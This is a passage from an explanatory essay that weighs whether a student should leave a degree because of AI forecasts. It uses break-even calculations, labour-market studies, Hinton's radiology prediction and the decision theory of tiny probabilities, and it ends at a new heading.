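With k at 25% and G at $200,000, the threshold is about 70%, fairly close to where it started.

### Which inputs drive the answer

The table changes one feature of the original example at a time, with k and G at zero.

| | Break-even probability, if the change comes before graduation or never | Break-even yearly hazard | Equivalent median |
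|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 76% | 8.4% | 8 years |
| Premium of $15,000 instead of $30,000 | 51% | 3.8% | 18 years |
| Discount rate of 6% instead of 3% | 58% | 5.7% | 12 years |
| Premium lasts 20 years instead of 40 | 62% | 7.6% | 9 years |
| Premium starts 7 years later | 70% | 4.7% | 14 years |

The size of the premium matters most, and doubling the cost would have the same effect as halving the premium. The length of the career makes little difference to the break-even hazard, because at 8% a year the career is unlikely to last into its later decades. A high hazard therefore removes much of the advantage that younger students normally have over a forty-year-old who is thinking of retraining.

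Adding seven years of training before the higher pay begins, even at no extra cost, cuts the break-even hazard almost in half. To bring it back to 8.4%, the premium would have to be about $68,000 a year instead of $30,000. Long professional training therefore needs a large payoff, which medicine offers.

### The same calculation with current returns

The example's figures are close to current American estimates. *Is College Still Worth It?* (Jaison Abel and Richard Deitz, 2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, puts the total cost of a four-year degree at $180,000, of which $30,000 is fees after financial aid and $150,000 is lost wages. It puts the premium at just over $32,000 a year, with the median graduate earning about $80,000 and the median worker with only a high school diploma earning $47,000.

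If she receives $32,000 a year over the same forty years, B is about $657,000. The break-even probability falls from 76% to 73%, and the retained value that makes the degree safe in every case rises from 24% to 27%. With a G of $200,000, the threshold is 56%.

Abel and Deitz also calculate the degree's internal rate of return, the discount rate at which its benefits exactly equal its costs. Their figure for the typical graduate is 12.5%. Because a hazard acts like extra discounting, a student can turn any such rate R into a break-even hazard, using her own discount rate r:

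h = 1 − (1 + r)/(1 + R)

This assumes that she stops paying for the training once the change comes. With R at 12.5% and r at 3%, the answer is again 8.4%. *When College Might Not Be Worth It* (2025), the companion post from Liberty Street Economics, gives returns for less fortunate students, which convert in the same way.

| | Rate of return | Break-even yearly hazard | Equivalent median |
|---|---|---|---|
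| Typical graduate, four years | 12.5% | 8.4% | 8 years |
| No financial aid | About 10% | 6.4% | 11 years |
| Five years to finish | About 9% | 5.5% | 12 years |
| Six years to finish | About 7% | 3.7% | 18 years |
| Graduate at the 25th percentile of earnings | 2.6% | None | Never pays at a 3% discount rate |

For a degree to pay off, a student who takes six years instead of four needs transformative AI to arrive about ten years later. For roughly the bottom quarter of graduates by earnings, the degree doesn't pay off even if transformative AI never arrives. Some of them chose satisfying work over better-paid work, so they may not regret the financial loss.

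All these returns are for people who finished. In a reply to readers, the two economists estimated that including the risk of dropping out would lower the return by about one and a half percentage points. That would give a return of 11% and a break-even hazard of 7.2%. They also acknowledge that graduates might have earned more anyway because they were more able, but they say that studies correcting for this find similar returns.

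The College Board's *A College Degree Still Pays Off* (2026) reports that the typical graduate recovers the cost by their mid-30s. For someone who graduates at 22, the invented degree pays for itself at about 29 with a flat premium, or about 33 if the premium grows from $15,000 to $45,000. The growing premium is probably more realistic, since its result is closer to the reported figure. The College Board runs the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and has an interest in people going to college, but its figure puts the break-even age later than the flat-premium calculation does.

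Returns also depend on the subject studied. Liberty Street Economics finds the highest returns in engineering, mathematics and computing, and business and economics. Computing is a difficult case for our student because it has paid well in the past but is also the skill she fears AI will replace. She can use the past return as her value for B, but it is very little help in estimating k.

Returns to graduate degrees vary even more. Angelo (2026), in *College grads in ‘AI-proof’ careers...*, reports estimates by the economists Joseph Altonji and Zhengren Zhu, who used Texas records and allowed for what each student would have earned without the degree. After costs, a medical degree raises lifetime income by 173%, even though students pay $228,959 for it on average. A law degree adds 41%, an MBA 13% and a graduate degree in computer science 6%, while one in psychology lowers lifetime income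 by 8%. These percentages aren't yearly rates of return, so they can't be used in the formula above. But a degree that adds only 6% over a whole career could easily lose money if transformative change cuts that career short. A graduate degree in psychology loses money even without such a change, so it isn't worth paying for just because it leads to a job AI can't do.

### Whether the premium is already falling

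B should describe a world without the change, so past earnings are the right basis for estimating it, unless the change has already begun to affect them. The College Board says graduates' earnings advantage of about 60% has been stable for decades. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín find that their measure of the college wage premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026 (abstract posted in Marginal Revolution, *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, 2026). They link about 28% of the fall to occupations' exposure to generative AI, but say this doesn't establish cause. The blogger who posted the abstract doesn't think AI is driving the fall.

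Some of the weakness predates generative AI. According to the Minneapolis Fed's summary of research by Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, employers had become more willing by the 2000s to hire high school graduates when college graduates' wages rose. The recent fall makes little difference to the student so far. If the dollar premium fell by the same proportion, about 8%, the break-even probability would drop from 73% to 70%.

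Wages in occupations exposed to AI give a first, rough idea of retained value. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares occupations near the top and bottom of the range of AI exposure. In official statistics, wages in the more exposed group fell by 4.9% relative to the less exposed group. In data from job postings and employment records, the relative fall was 8.71% for advertised wages and 10.76% for starting wages. If the largest of these falls applied to a graduate's whole career and other workers' pay did not change, her $80,000 salary would drop by about $8,600 and she would keep roughly three quarters of the premium. Her salary would have to drop by nearly 30% for retained value to fall to 27%, the point at which an immediate change would make the degree a loss.

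The wage data describe AI that does part of a job, so they don't show what would happen if AI could do all of it, and k could fall abruptly from three quarters to nearly zero. Still, the evidence suggests that students are mistaken if they drop out because they think AI has already ruined the value of a degree.

### Whether people train less when they expect less time

The formulas describe how a person who cares about money should respond to a shorter horizon. Economists have studied how people actually respond by looking at cases in which illness, or relief from a danger, changed their life expectancy.

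Huntington disease is an inherited brain disorder that gradually disables and then kills. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, studied people born with a 50% risk of it. Before age 30 and before any symptoms, some learned from a genetic test whether they carried the mutation. Of those who learned that they carried it, 36% completed a bachelor's degree, compared with 66% of those who learned that they did not.

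Before they knew their results, the two groups were about equally likely to have finished high school. People tested between 35 and 45, too late for the result to affect college, also showed no significant difference in education. Both checks support the view that the news itself caused the gap. But the comparison includes 114 people with the mutation and only 36 without it, and most people at risk choose not to take the test. Oddly, people who received bad news had about as much education as people who had not been tested. Oster and colleagues think this is because people who seek testing tend to be better educated already.

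They also compared people by the age at which symptoms first appeared, since symptoms reveal the disease without a test. People whose symptoms began between 17 and 24 were about 33 percentage points less likely to complete a degree than people at risk who had no symptoms by 30. For those whose symptoms began between 25 and 30, the gap was 14 points, though they had been just as likely to start college. The disease eventually damages thinking, which could cause such gaps even if people made no decisions based on their future, but scores on mental tests declined very little in the first years of symptoms.

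From these gaps they calculated an elasticity, the percentage change in education that goes with a 1% change in years of healthy life. For completing college, it was 0.41 in the comparison by symptoms and 0.89 in the comparison by test results. The abstract of the published version, by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) under the same title, gives around 1.0, but for attending college, so the two versions aren't directly comparable. If a horizon shrinks by 10%, the 0.41 figure implies about 4% less college completion, and the published figure implies about 10% less college attendance. When quoting the size of the effect, it helps to say which version it comes from.

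Training for promotion, which few people do for pleasure, was more sensitive, with an elasticity of 1.41 in the working paper. In the group with the earliest symptoms, predicted training of this kind was zero, but about 10% finished college even though they had almost no time left to benefit financially. Oster and colleagues suggest that people study partly because they enjoy it. A student who would enjoy four years of college can subtract the value of that enjoyment from C.

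Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney's *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments* examines Sri Lanka from 1946 to 1953, when deaths in childbirth fell by 70%, from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 live births. Women had about five children each, so the earlier rate meant a lifetime risk of around 9%. The fall raised life expectancy for girls but not for boys, and it was much larger in some of the country's nineteen districts than in others. The economists could therefore test whether girls' schooling rose more, relative to boys', in districts where deaths in childbirth fell more.

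The fall in deaths from childbirth added 1.5 years to women's life expectancy between 15 and 65, and about 0.17 years to the schooling of the girls affected. The elasticity of schooling with respect to life expectancy was between 0.6 and 1.0. Childbirth is a useful case because it doesn't make schoolchildren ill, so healthier pupils can't explain the result. The method assumes that families noticed the danger receding and revised their expectations, though nobody recorded what they expected. The assumption is reasonable because the risk was so large and visible.

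The girls in Sri Lanka got about 0.11 more years of schooling for each extra year of life expectancy, which is small compared with what a simple model predicts. In Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney's model, each additional year of school raises pay by the same percentage, and a boy with a known lifespan gets exactly one more year of school for each extra year of life. They meant the model to show the direction of the effect, which it predicts correctly.

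### A shortened life and a devalued skill

The formulas give the same result whether extra pay stops because the worker has died or because nobody needs her skill, so both studies are relevant to the student's problem. In both, people who expect fewer years of benefit invest less in education. But the two cases differ in other ways that affect what the student should do.

Unlike someone who dies at 45, a student whose skill loses its value at 45 still needs an income at 60. Huntington disease also shortens the time over which every kind of training earns a return, so a patient can't avoid the loss by studying nursing instead of programming. For a student who fears only for programming, the sensible response may be the same amount of education in a different subject, or more education later. An elasticity estimated from patients wouldn't capture either response.

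One patient's illness also doesn't change wages. AI could lower the pay of graduates and other workers together, in which case the premium might hold up better than either group's salary, or it could lower only graduates' pay. She can't learn which from the Huntington and Sri Lankan studies, because in both the labour market stayed the same and only the number of years changed.

Finally, a genetic test gives a person a firm answer about the mutation, and Sri Lankan families could see that fewer mothers were dying. The student, by contrast, has forecasts that moved by two or three years within a few months. Neither study measured how strongly people cut back on training when the news is this uncertain.

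## What each mistake has cost people

In the earlier example, the student loses about $466,000 if she leaves college and no transformative change comes, and $150,000 if she stays and the change makes her degree worthless. Her degree was invented, but real people have made both mistakes. A leading expert told students to abandon the long training for radiology, and the change he expected did not come by his deadline. For the opposite mistake, economists have followed workers in Sweden and the United States whose occupations shrank.

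### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

The advice made sense if the forecast was right, because the training takes so long. An American radiologist spends four years in medical school and usually five more in residency. A student who entered medical school in the autumn of 2016 would have qualified in 2025, about four years after Hinton's deadline. A doctor who wrote about the prediction for The New Republic in 2024 had been a college junior when Hinton made it and was still in the second year of residency.

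The five years Hinton gave ended in 2021. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, writes that "radiologists are thriving." Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to judge whether a machine could diagnose from images, but whether anyone should still train as a radiologist also depended on many things outside his expertise, such as what else radiologists do and whether hospitals order more scans once each one takes less time to read.

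Hinton was right that AI would become useful in radiology, and the technology has at least partly arrived, but radiologists' skill has kept its value. One Mayo Clinic radiologist said an AI tool saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. The clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Hinton's prediction helped prompt the clinic's radiologists to set up a team to assess such tools.

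In 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and doctors to interpret most images together. Someone who starts medical school in 2026 could not practise as a radiologist before about 2035, so she can take little assurance about her prospects from the failure of a forecast for 2021.

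### How many students turned away

Reeder and Lee (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology*, surveyed 463 students at 32 American medical schools online between February and April 2020. They compared how students ranked radiology with AI in mind and how they would have ranked it otherwise. Health Imaging's *Artificial intelligence deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology* reports that 21.4% (about 99 students) would have put radiology first without AI, and 17.7% (about 82) did with AI. The difference, about 17 students, is roughly one-sixth of those who would otherwise have put radiology first, but less than 4% of all respondents.

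At least two reports overstated this result. Ridley wrote in *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* that one in six medical students had opted against radiology because of AI, a figure more than four times too large. Becker's Hospital Review made the same mistake in its opening sentence, though its list of key findings correctly applies the figure only to students who would otherwise have put radiology first.

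Other surveys produced more alarming numbers. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. team analyzes medical students' views on AI, radiology* reports that about half of nearly 500 British medical students said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. Ridley's *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?* describes an American survey of more than 150 members of radiology interest groups, nearly half of whom had become less enthusiastic. These answers don't conflict with the one-sixth figure, because a student who becomes less keen on radiology may still choose it, or may never have been going to.

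Some of the fear seems to have come from hearsay. In Reeder and Lee's survey, students who had heard more opinions about AI from other people in medicine tended to rank radiology lower. The British students who had received some teaching about AI were more likely to consider radiology than those who hadn't, though students who already liked the field may have sought out the teaching. By 2026 the fear had faded, at least in Canada. RT Medical describes a survey of 401 Canadian students and residents in which only 2.5% called AI extremely influential in their choice, while 57% called it slightly or moderately influential.

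Hinton's remark can't have reduced the number of newly qualified radiologists before 2022, because a student in her final year of medical school when he spoke would have finished residency that year at the earliest. Even after 2022, hospitals have one radiologist fewer only if a residency place stays empty. If another applicant takes it, Hinton has influenced who becomes a radiologist but not how many there are. The students in these surveys were stating preferences, so blaming him for any present shortage would require evidence from application records that radiology places went unfilled after 2016 and that AI was the reason.

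The students who followed the advice also made a smaller sacrifice than our student is considering. They stayed in medicine, and a student who became a cardiologist instead of a radiologist kept most or all of the large income gain from a medical degree. She lost at most the difference in pay between the two specialties, plus whatever she would have enjoyed about radiology.

### Leaving a degree and going back

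A college student who leaves gives up much more, and the loss grows as she nears graduation. Suppose our student leaves the hypothetical degree after two years. She has already spent half of the $150,000, so she could have earned the whole premium for another $75,000. At that point the premium is worth about $654,000, so she loses about $579,000 if no change comes. This figure assumes that half a degree is worth nothing, so it is somewhat too high if employers pay a little extra for two years of college.

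If she returns after a two-year gap, finishes, and retires at the same age she would have otherwise, she misses two years of higher pay. The gap costs her about $50,000 in all, less than a tenth of the cost of never finishing.

So the cost of leaving wrongly depends mainly on how likely she is to go back. If she has a 50% chance of returning, her expected loss is about $314,000, and each additional ten percentage points reduces it by about $53,000. That chance is also hard for her to judge. A student who leaves at twenty because she believes the world is about to change will probably intend to return if it doesn't, but by twenty-three she may have a job, a lease or a child, and her university may no longer accept her old credits.

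### How a false alarm changes the market

If many students react to the same alarm, they change the market they were trying to predict. Economist Richard Freeman's 1976 paper, *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, explained swings in engineers' pay this way. Students choose a subject based on what it pays today, but they graduate years later, along with everyone else who did the same. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* describes the resulting cycle. High pay attracts too many students into engineering, which creates a surplus of engineers and lowers pay. New students then stay away, and a few years later employers again can't find enough engineers.

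A scare could start such a cycle. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frightening forecast cuts enrolment in a four-year course by 20%. Four years later there are 20% fewer graduates, and employers, who still need the usual number, raise starting pay by 20%. The higher pay attracts more students, and enrolment rises to 12% above normal. When those students graduate, pay falls to about 12% below normal and enrolment drops to about 7% below. If a 1% shortfall in graduates raises pay by b% and 1% higher pay raises enrolment by d%, each swing is b × d times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. Here b is 1 and d is 0.6, so the swings die away, but they would grow if b × d were above 1.

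Kuehn and Salzman explain that engineering is prone to such cycles because its courses are long and tightly prescribed, so supply lags behind demand. Pay can rise steeply in the meantime because firms can't easily find substitutes for an engineer's skills. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), a Virginia Tech thesis, found that a version of Freeman's model closely matched engineering enrolment from 1948 to 1986. The main influences on enrolment included research and development spending and engineers' starting pay relative to other graduates' incomes. Economists have reported similar patterns in medicine, accounting and Dutch technical training.

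Two things weaken the cycle. Students who look ahead and notice how many others are enrolling bring the market to balance sooner. Employers who can hire engineers from abroad can fill a gap in about a year, so pay swings less, according to an appendix from the US National Academies.

The model implies that if the forecast is wrong, our student loses more by leaving computing when other people leave too. If half her class leaves, those who stay will be scarce and well paid when they graduate, while the subjects that looked safe from AI may be crowded. She can't count on higher pay if she stays, though, because if the forecast is right, employers will want fewer graduates at the same time as fewer arrive, and pay may not rise at all.

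### What Swedish workers lost when their occupations shrank

Researchers can measure the cost of carrying on wrongly by comparing people who stayed in an occupation as it declined with similar people whose occupations did not decline. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, found both groups in Swedish records. They followed about 877,000 workers aged 25 to 36 in 1985 and added up each person's earnings until 2013.

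Edin and colleagues counted an occupation, such as typing, as declining if its employment in the United States had fallen by at least a quarter since the mid-1980s. They took the classification from American handbooks partly because Swedish earnings and employment affect each other, which would have made the comparison less reliable. They then compared workers of the same sex, age, education, income and region, and in the strictest version also workers in similar occupations and industries. Men in declining occupations had scored lower on military tests of ability, but the difference almost vanished among comparable workers.

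Employment in the declining occupations fell by roughly 20 to 35% relative to the others, but the people who had worked in them lost much less. Over 28 years, they earned about 5% less in total than similar workers, or about 2% less in the strictest comparison. They worked two to six fewer months, out of an average of about 23 years.

Only 29% of all the workers were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013, and those who started in a declining occupation were about half as likely to have stayed. Employers also had time to cut staff by not replacing retirees. The losses built up slowly and were larger during recessions. In the strictest comparison, none appeared for the first five to ten years.

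Workers who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation did much worse than average, losing 8 to 11% of their earnings and more than a year of employment. A simple economic model predicts that the best workers would lose the most, because an outstanding typist is unlikely to be equally outstanding as a cashier, while a poor typist gives up little by changing jobs. Edin and colleagues suggest that able workers find their next job quickly, while those who struggled in their old occupation tend to struggle to get into a new one. Workers in the lowest-paid third spent 63 more days unemployed than similar workers in stable occupations.

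These losses are small in the degree calculation. A graduate earning $80,000, of which $33,000 is the degree premium, would keep 88% of the premium after a 5% pay cut and 73% after an 11% cut, the worst figure for the lowest-paid third. Both are far above the 27% she needs for the degree to pay off even if the change comes at once. In a decline like Sweden's, a student who had stayed in college would still be far better off than one who had dropped out.

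AI could bring a different kind of decline. Edin and colleagues give reasons why future losses could be larger than those they measured. Machines may replace occupations faster, and at a time when jobs in general are getting worse. The Swedish declines also largely spared the most skilled occupations, where people have spent years learning skills that are worth little elsewhere. The typist who retrained could move into another occupation, but if Lifland and colleagues are right about AI that can automate all white-collar work, many of the occupations she might have chosen would be shrinking at the same time.

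Sweden also spends heavily on helping people change jobs, which may have limited the losses. The same economists found similarly modest average losses in the United States, but with less precise data.

### What happened to the telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the national telephone network, and most of the jobs disappeared. The switches reached different cities in different years, and *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) uses those differences to measure the effects.

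They studied young women who might have become operators separately from women who already were. For the first group, they compared women who came of age before and after their city automated. They traced existing operators from one census to the next, ten years later, using genealogical records to find those who had changed their names when they married. They compared each operator with working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood, in cities that did and did not automate, as they explain in a summary for the Cato Institute.

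Young women who came too late to be operators were about as likely to have a job as those before them. They found middle-skill clerical work or lower-skill service work, some of it in new kinds of jobs. But Feigenbaum and Gross report that women who had already been operators were more likely a decade later to be out of work or in lower-paid occupations than similar women elsewhere.

The evidence since 2022 suggests that students have more reason to worry than people ten years into the job, even though students can still go where the new work is.

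### Young workers since ChatGPT

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that appear in the data for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, and tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

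Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and overall employment kept growing.

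The gap exists because firms have been hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations, not because they have been dismissing them at a higher rate than others. Starting pay hasn't fallen noticeably either, so graduates lose out by not being hired. Suppose the missing 19% of workers each spend five years on ordinary pay before finding graduate work. In the invented example, each of them loses about $122,000 of the premium, while the rest of the class loses nothing.

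These young people could hardly have planned for it. Those who were between 22 and 25 in June 2026 and had gone straight to college started between about 2019 and 2022, so nearly all of them had picked a college, and many had picked a subject, before ChatGPT existed.

The gap is widest where people use AI to do a task for them, and young workers' employment has held up better where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. They stress that this part of the evidence is only suggestive. The finding is awkward for students, because textbook knowledge is most of what a degree provides.

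Leaving college wouldn't protect her. Exposed jobs have also fallen behind in occupations where few workers have degrees, such as office clerk, and the gap in those occupations extends to workers up to age 30.

### Whether AI is the reason

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. Other economists have proposed several alternative explanations.

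Interest rates look like a weak explanation for the fall in young people's jobs, though economists at Google blamed them, as Fortune (2026) reports. Rates rose steeply from March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, but the occupations most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between those most and least exposed to AI stays at 18 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked.

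Remote work is a stronger rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs that AI can help with are mostly jobs that people can do from home, so a study of one can easily pick up the effect of the other. Exposure to either one, tested alone, predicts a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler test both together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often cannot be distinguished from chance. They argue that new staff are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when working remotely, which makes experienced hires more attractive.

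The timing partly supports them. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the junior share of hiring started to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. He thinks the explanations are compatible, because remote work broke junior jobs into routine pieces that machines could then take over.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's test as closely as they could on the payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a smaller junior share of hiring. They attribute the disagreement to the data, since Lambert and Schindler rely on online CVs and job advertisements. They also acknowledge that the decline started early. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and some of the later fall only reversed that boom. They estimate that the gap has fallen about 30 points from its 2020 peak,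 of which 13 points were a return to normal and 17 were new.

Education makes the most difference to the 18-point gap, which halves to 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. That could mean that something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as the pandemic's disruption of schools and colleges. It could also mean that AI hurts workers because they rely on the knowledge that degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

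The payroll sample also may not represent the whole country. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but only about 2 in a large government survey. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but they differ on education, health and public administration. Our computer science student can therefore take the finding more seriously than a student of nursing or teaching can.

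Her first job may be hard to find whatever the cause, but the cause affects what happens next. If remote work is mainly responsible, firms can learn to supervise beginners better, as Lambert and Schindler hope, and the entry-level jobs may return. If AI is responsible, each new model could widen the gap.

### Setting the errors side by side

The table applies these findings to the invented degree and assumes a salary of $80,000 for the two Swedish rows. Those rows are upper estimates because the Swedish losses came mostly late in people's careers, when discounting makes them smaller, and because workers in the lowest-paid third would earn less than $80,000.

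| What happens | Compared with | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves after two years, for good, and no change comes | Finishing | $579,000 |
| She never starts, and no change comes | Finishing | $466,000 |
| She leaves after two years, returns two years later, and no change comes | Finishing without a gap | $50,000 |
| She stays, and the degree is worthless by graduation | Never starting | $150,000 |
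| She stays, and her occupation shrinks as the Swedish ones did | A similar job that didn't shrink | $33,000–82,000 |
| The same, in the lowest-paid third | A similar job that didn't shrink | $131,000–181,000 |

Wrongly leaving a degree program usually costs a student more than wrongly staying. By staying, she can lose only what she puts in and whatever else she could have done with the time. If she leaves, she loses the income the degree would have brought her over forty years, though going back stops further losses.

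She can undo the mistake of leaving for as long as a college will take her, although she loses something with each year of delay, but she can't get back four years spent on a worthless degree. By changing occupation, though, the Swedish workers recovered most of what they might have lost, so the mistake of training for the wrong work has also been partly reversible when other work was available.

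Age affects the losses from the two mistakes differently. A twenty-year-old who wrongly abandons training gives up more years of higher pay than an older person would. When people wrongly carried on, the losses fell on whichever workers employers cut back on. These were operators already in the job in the 1920s and 1930s, and new graduates since 2022. Swedes who were 37 to 48 in 1985 lost about as much as the younger group, and about half of their lost working time came from retiring earlier. Those already over 48 lost less, because most of them retired before the decline had gone far.

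The person who gives the advice seldom bears the consequences of either mistake. Hinton has had to explain himself in newspapers, but a student who gave up radiology because of him lives with a different career. The Swedish figures are for earnings before tax, so taxes and benefits will have spread part of the loss to other people. If students wrongly leave an occupation in large numbers, the shortages that the cobweb model predicts will also hurt employers and customers.

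### When staying is the more expensive mistake

Earlier, B was the value of the degree's extra pay, C its cost, k the share of B that survives the change, and G the extra gain from having used the years differently if the change comes. Leaving wrongly loses B − C, and staying wrongly loses C + G − kB. Leaving is the more expensive mistake only if

B × (1 + k) > 2C + G

If k and G are zero, the degree must pay back more than twice its cost. The invented degree pays back about four times its cost.

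Debt rarely makes staying wrongly the more expensive mistake unless the degree adds little to her pay. If she borrows the whole $150,000 at 7% and repays it over the ten years after graduation, the repayments are worth about $212,000 today at her 3% discount rate. Leaving wrongly then loses her $404,000, which is still nearly twice as much as staying wrongly. But if the degree raises her pay by only $15,000 a year, staying wrongly loses her $212,000 and leaving wrongly loses her $96,000. If she stayed wrongly, she would also owe the money without the income that was supposed to repay it.

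A better use of the same years makes staying the worse mistake only if it is much better. For the original degree, G must exceed about $316,000. The earlier job offer, at $50,000 a year above ordinary wages, is enough by itself, because wrongly leaving would then cost her $266,000, while wrongly staying would cost $350,000.

When her skills are narrow and she can switch subjects instead of quitting, staying becomes the more expensive mistake. Say a different degree would take her one extra year and raise her pay by $27,000 a year instead of $30,000. If she switches and programming turns out fine, she loses about $122,000. If she stays and AI makes programming worthless while the other subject keeps its value, she loses about $494,000. The break-even probability for switching is only about 20%, compared with 76% for dropping out. But the 20% applies only to a change that ruins programming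 and spares the other subject, which is less likely than transformative change as a whole. If AI makes both subjects worthless, she has paid for an extra year and gained nothing by switching.

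## Small probabilities and very large stakes

So far we have considered only how the change would affect the student's earnings. Some people who leave college because of AI are thinking of something much bigger, such as human extinction. An outcome that large can still have no bearing on her decision, even though it can seem absurd to weigh it against a $466,000 loss.

### When the size of a catastrophe cancels out

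Suppose there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe causing a loss of X strikes just before she graduates, and that she can do nothing to prevent or soften it. The other figures come from the invented degree.

| | Catastrophe (20%) | No catastrophe (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | −X − $150,000 | $466,000 |
| She leaves | −X | $0 |
| Staying minus leaving | −$150,000 | $466,000 |

X appears in the rows for both staying and leaving, so it cancels when she subtracts one from the other. Staying is better by 0.8 × $466,000 − 0.2 × $150,000, or about $343,000, whether X is a million dollars or the end of humanity. The probability of the catastrophe still matters, because she should leave if it is above 76%. If the catastrophe would kill her, she may want to replace the $150,000 with the value of whatever she would have enjoyed doing in her last four years, but that figure doesn't depend on X either.

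X matters only if her choice changes the chance of the catastrophe. If leaving would lower that chance by δ, she gains δ × X, and she should leave if this is more than $343,000. If she values her own life at $10 million and counts nothing else, δ has to be above 3.4 percentage points, and no student has that much influence. If she values the lives of all 8 billion people alive at $10 million each, X is $80 quadrillion, and δ has to be only about one in 230 billion.

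### Pascal's mugging

That last figure should make her suspicious, because almost any cause could claim a one in 230 billion chance of saving everyone. *Pascal's Mugging*, a short dialogue published in 2009 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about this kind of reasoning. Its victim is Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day and use magic to give him a vast number of extra happy days.

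Pascal might put the chance that the stranger is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion. The stranger then offers something worth more than a quadrillion times the wallet, and if Pascal goes by expected value, he has to hand over the wallet. A lower probability doesn't protect him, because the stranger can always raise the offer.

### Recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

Pascal could refuse, but it is hard to find a general rule that justifies refusing. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying man holds a ticket that guarantees him one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives him a 99.9% chance of ten years. The man accepts, and the devil offers more swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them to 99.9% of what it was.

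Each swap looks good on its own, but the chance of getting anything falls to a half after 693 swaps and to below one in 10²¹ after 50,000. By then the man has traded away a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** The man gives up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. He makes all 50,000 swaps.
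- **Timidity.** At some point he refuses a swap although the chance of success would fall only slightly, and no increase in the prize, however large, would change his mind.
- **Intransitivity.** He thinks each ticket is better than the one before but denies that the last is better than the first.

If he is not timid and his preferences are transitive, he prefers each ticket to the one before it, and therefore prefers the last ticket to the first.

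Maximizing expected value leads to recklessness whenever there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. The obvious solution is to assume a limit. It may be reasonable to think that the value of a longer life is limited for the person living it, so that the billionth year adds almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit harder to believe in when the value comes from saving other people, because saving one more person seems to matter just as much after a billion rescues as after none.

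They also show that timidity leads to strange results even when no outcome is certain. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person may think this at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose the ticket is changed so that 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save 999. The new ticket is clearly better. Changing those numbers to 100,000 and 998 improves it again. After a thousand such changes, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives and otherwise saves nobody. The timid person must then judge it no better than the original ticket, even though each change looked like an obvious improvement.

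### Wilkinson's defence of taking the long shot

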